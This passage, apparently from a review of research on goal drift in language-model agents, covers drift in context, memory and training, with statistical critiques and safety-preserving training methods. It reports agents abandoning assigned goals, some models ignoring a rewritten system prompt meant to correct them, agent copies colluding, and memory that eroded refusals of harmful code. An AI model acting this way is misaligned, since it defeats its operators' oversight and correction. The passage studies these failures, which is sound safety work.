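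### Drift within one context

Drift in a language-model agent can build up in its context, its stored memory or its weights, and each has a different remedy. The context, which the model reads before each reply, consists of its instructions and everything that has happened so far in the conversation or task. Starting with an empty context removes any drift that has built up there. Drift in stored memory lasts until somebody deletes that memory, and drift in the weights lasts until somebody retrains the model or restores an older copy.

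Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied drift within a context by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The operator's instructions, given in the system prompt, were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its assigned goal with the share in a run without pressure. Scores range from 0, meaning no drift, to 1.

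When the prompt simply stated profit as the goal, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, generally considered the more capable models, drifted the most. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought stocks that conflicted with its original goal, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). It did sometimes keep a few that it should have sold. Across models, agents failed to sell the wrong stocks more often than they bought them.

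To investigate the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, so context length did not explain the effect. When the team replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Copying would make drift reinforce itself, since each wrong action becomes another example to copy, but it would also help a well-behaved agent stay that way.

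*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. It measured the current state of the portfolio, so an agent that corrected its course could return to a score of 0. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift.

They then gave each newer model the context and portfolio of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, and let it continue for ten steps. This is close to the test the toy model requires, because the agents start far from their goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original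 goal, so a model's stability when it started without drift did not predict whether it would recover from drift.

Some of these failures may not be goal drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a version with a temporary goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. Their scores would fall only gradually as new purchases diluted the old ones, and ten steps might be too few to show where they settled. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital triage simulation, which suggested that the effect of an inherited context depends heavily on the environment.

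Another of their experiments tested whether agents accept correction. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the Claude version that reasons at length usually switched. Yet when a user message contradicted the system prompt at the start, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than any other model outside the GPT family. An agent's obedience at the beginning of a task may therefore be a poor predictor of how it responds to correction later.

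### An equilibrium in conversation?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversation levels off instead of growing. They compared small open models, such as LLaMA 3.1 8B and 70B, with GPT-4.1 over several turns. They measured drift at turn t as Dₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. In one task, the model had to rewrite a passage under fixed rules while it received more and more requests to break them. In the other, it played a customer in conversations about shopping or flights.

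To find the level at which drift would stop, they fitted the line

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above the estimated resting level, −a/b, and rise when it is below. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the rewriting task, b was −1.05 and the resting level was 14.8. In the toy model, the corresponding slope near the stable point is −0.06.

A slope near −1 is not evidence of a force that corrects drift. If the divergence at every turn were an independent random draw with an average of 15, it would fall by 3 on average after a turn at 18 and rise by 2 on average after a turn at 13. The fitted slope would be about −1 even though nothing carried over from one turn to the next. A lasting difference in style between the two models would also produce a stable level of divergence, even if neither had drifted.

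The rewriting task had only eight turns, which gives seven changes to fit. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no resting level, typically produces a negative slope. The fitted slope for the 8-billion-parameter model with reminders of the rules was −2.44. Taken literally, this would mean that each deviation is followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the swings in divergence would keep growing.

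The evidence that reminders help is better, though the effect is modest. In the customer conversations, repeating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Average scores for alignment with the customer's profile and goal, given by another language model on a five-point scale, rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall in the fitted resting level with reminders, but in the rewriting task it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Their results show no runaway drift in short conversations, but they do not establish an equilibrium.

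### Drift through stored memory

Many agents keep records of earlier tasks and consult them later, so a single bad experience can affect behaviour long after the conversation where it happened, even though the weights stay the same.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents a growing history of their own decisions and rewards. The agents solved mathematics problems either with a programming tool, which subtracted 0.7 from their reward, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or more than 10 on a hard one. Each round added easy problems to the history, and the agents then faced hard ones.

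The agents included the small model Qwen3-4B in its original form and in two versions trained to use the tool appropriately. One version was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The other was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. The table gives the percentage of hard problems on which each agent used the tool.

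| Rounds | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 45.2 | 59.2 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 45.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 47.1 | 24.8 | 28.7 | 17.2 |

GPT-4.1-mini's tool use levelled off after the first round, while that of the three Qwen agents was still falling when the experiment ended. The trained versions were more accurate than the original on hard problems at the start but less accurate by the end. The experiment shows recent rewards overriding a trained preference, though using a tool too rarely is more a bad habit than a conflict with human values.

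Han and colleagues also found something like a tipping point in groups. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. The colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough copies colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. The others' capital stayed the same. All eight copies saw the results before the next round. Collusion spread over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but declined, often almost to zero, when six or eight were needed.

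A rough calculation, not from the paper, suggests why. With these payoffs, an agent gains on average by colluding if collusion succeeds more than half the time. If the other seven agents each collude independently with the same probability, that requires a probability above about 9 per cent when two colluders are enough, 36 per cent when four are needed, 64 per cent for six and 91 per cent for eight. With a threshold of four, the original model initially colluded 76.8 per cent of the time, and training against collusion reduced this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. Even GRPO therefore left the group at about the break-even point, where a few early successes could push it towards more collusion.

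Training had a more lasting effect in a bargaining game in which agents had to keep pushing a shared value either up or down. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO rarely violated its assigned role throughout six rounds, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that store lessons from past work. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before these rounds, but 54.4 per cent afterwards with the summaries in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

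In a longer test, a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated requests. Every ten rounds, the researchers checked its responses to ten test queries. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. This looks more like one large shock than a steady drift, although a single run with ten test queries cannot show how often this happens.

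Deleting the bad record might repair such an agent, if someone can find that record and everything the agent has since derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds that the works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling it or recovering from errors. The survey describes rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier state, as the rarest capability.

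### Drift through further training

Further training can weaken alignment even if none of the training material is harmful. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. All the versions they tested became less safe. They repeated the training on two models with 7 billion weights and measured safety every ten steps on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses declined gradually over 200 steps, without the sudden collapse seen in the customer-service agent.

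One of the two was a base model, which has not had the usual training as a safe assistant, so the result may not carry over to finished products. But the same paper found a similar loss in an agent that was trained to operate a computer and chose new exercises based on its recent failures. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites. Afterwards, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

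A short course of safety training did little to restore what the earlier training had removed. It raised one base model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original level. In the terms of the toy model, this is a measurement of weak correction at one level of misalignment.

Another approach is to prevent the damage while training is under way. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, because both depend on the same weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, reduce this conflict with orthogonal gradient projection. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights increases an error fastest, so training normally moves the weights in the opposite direction. Their method calculates the gradients for a few samples of general skills, such as reasoning or truthfulness, and removes from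 the safety gradient any part that lies along them. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the gradients to be protected, the new gradient is

$$\tilde g=g-U\,(U^{\top}g)$$

Suppose a model has two weights, x = 1 and y = 0, and its error on general skills is (x² + y²)/2, which starts at 0.5. The gradient of this error is (1, 0). If the safety gradient is (−1, 1) and the step size is 0.1, an ordinary training step moves the weights to (1.1, −0.1) and raises the error on general skills to 0.61. Projection changes the safety gradient to (0, 1), so the weights move to (1, −0.1) and the error rises only to 0.505.

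The error still rises slightly because the projection is exact only for infinitely small steps. Ten steps in the same direction would take the weights to (1, −1) and double the error to 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the protected directions at regular intervals and claim only local, approximate protection.

They tested the method on two models that learned first from example answers and then from preferences between answers. Across ten tests of safety and general ability, projection raised the average gain from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama 3.1-8B. These averages combine the gain in safety with the effect on other abilities, so they do not show how much of their earlier ability the models kept.

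The method protects general skills during safety training, whereas keeping an aligned agent aligned requires protecting safe behaviour while it learns new skills. The same formula could in principle do that too, but these results do not include a test of it. Safe LoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to preserve safe behaviour during later training. It projects the changes from that training onto directions derived from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned original.

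Projection lowers the drift r but does not correct misalignment that has already occurred. An agent whose misalignment grows by 0.0001 per step instead of 0.01 takes a hundred times as long to reach the same point, but it still gets there if nothing corrects it. Such methods therefore need to be combined with some way of detecting and correcting the remaining misalignment. Taken too far, they could also block useful learning, because if every direction is protected, the model can't change at all.

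### Why a plateau does not establish convergence

Most of these tests lasted between three and a hundred rounds. If behaviour levels off in such a test, the agent may have reached a stable point, or it may still be changing too slowly to notice.

In the toy model, misalignment can grow slowly enough to be hard to detect. At r = 0.026 there is no stable point, and an agent that starts at d = 0 becomes fully misaligned after about 275 steps. It spends about 157 of those steps between d = 0.4 and d = 0.6, because drift exceeds correction by only 0.001 per step near d = 0.5. In a ten-step test near d = 0.5, misalignment would rise by about 0.01, which even a little noise would hide.

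More data would help, but a lot would be needed. In the toy model, small disturbances at the stable point shrink by 6 per cent per step. Estimating that rate from one noisy run with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 300 consecutive measurements. With seven changes, as in the rewriting task, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish slow correction from none.

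Steady behaviour also gives little warning of rare events. Suppose that in each round the customer-service agent has a 5.8 per cent chance of an experience that permanently corrupts its memory. It would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 50 rounds unharmed and passing every check, but even then its memory would probably be corrupted within the next 50.

Scores can also plateau because a test is too easy. Several newer models showed zero drift in the investment simulation from a clean start, but some failed as soon as they inherited a worse start. Arike and colleagues advise against using their original test to compare future models, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift scores were too low for the test to be informative.

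Testers can learn more by disturbing an agent than by watching it for longer. They could start copies at several levels of misalignment, as Menon and colleagues did with inherited contexts, and follow each one. If copies that start above and below some level both move towards it, that level is probably stable. The tipping point is at least as high as the highest starting point from which copies return. The result would apply only to the amount of drift present during the test. In the toy model, raising r from 0.024 to 0.026 removes the stable point.
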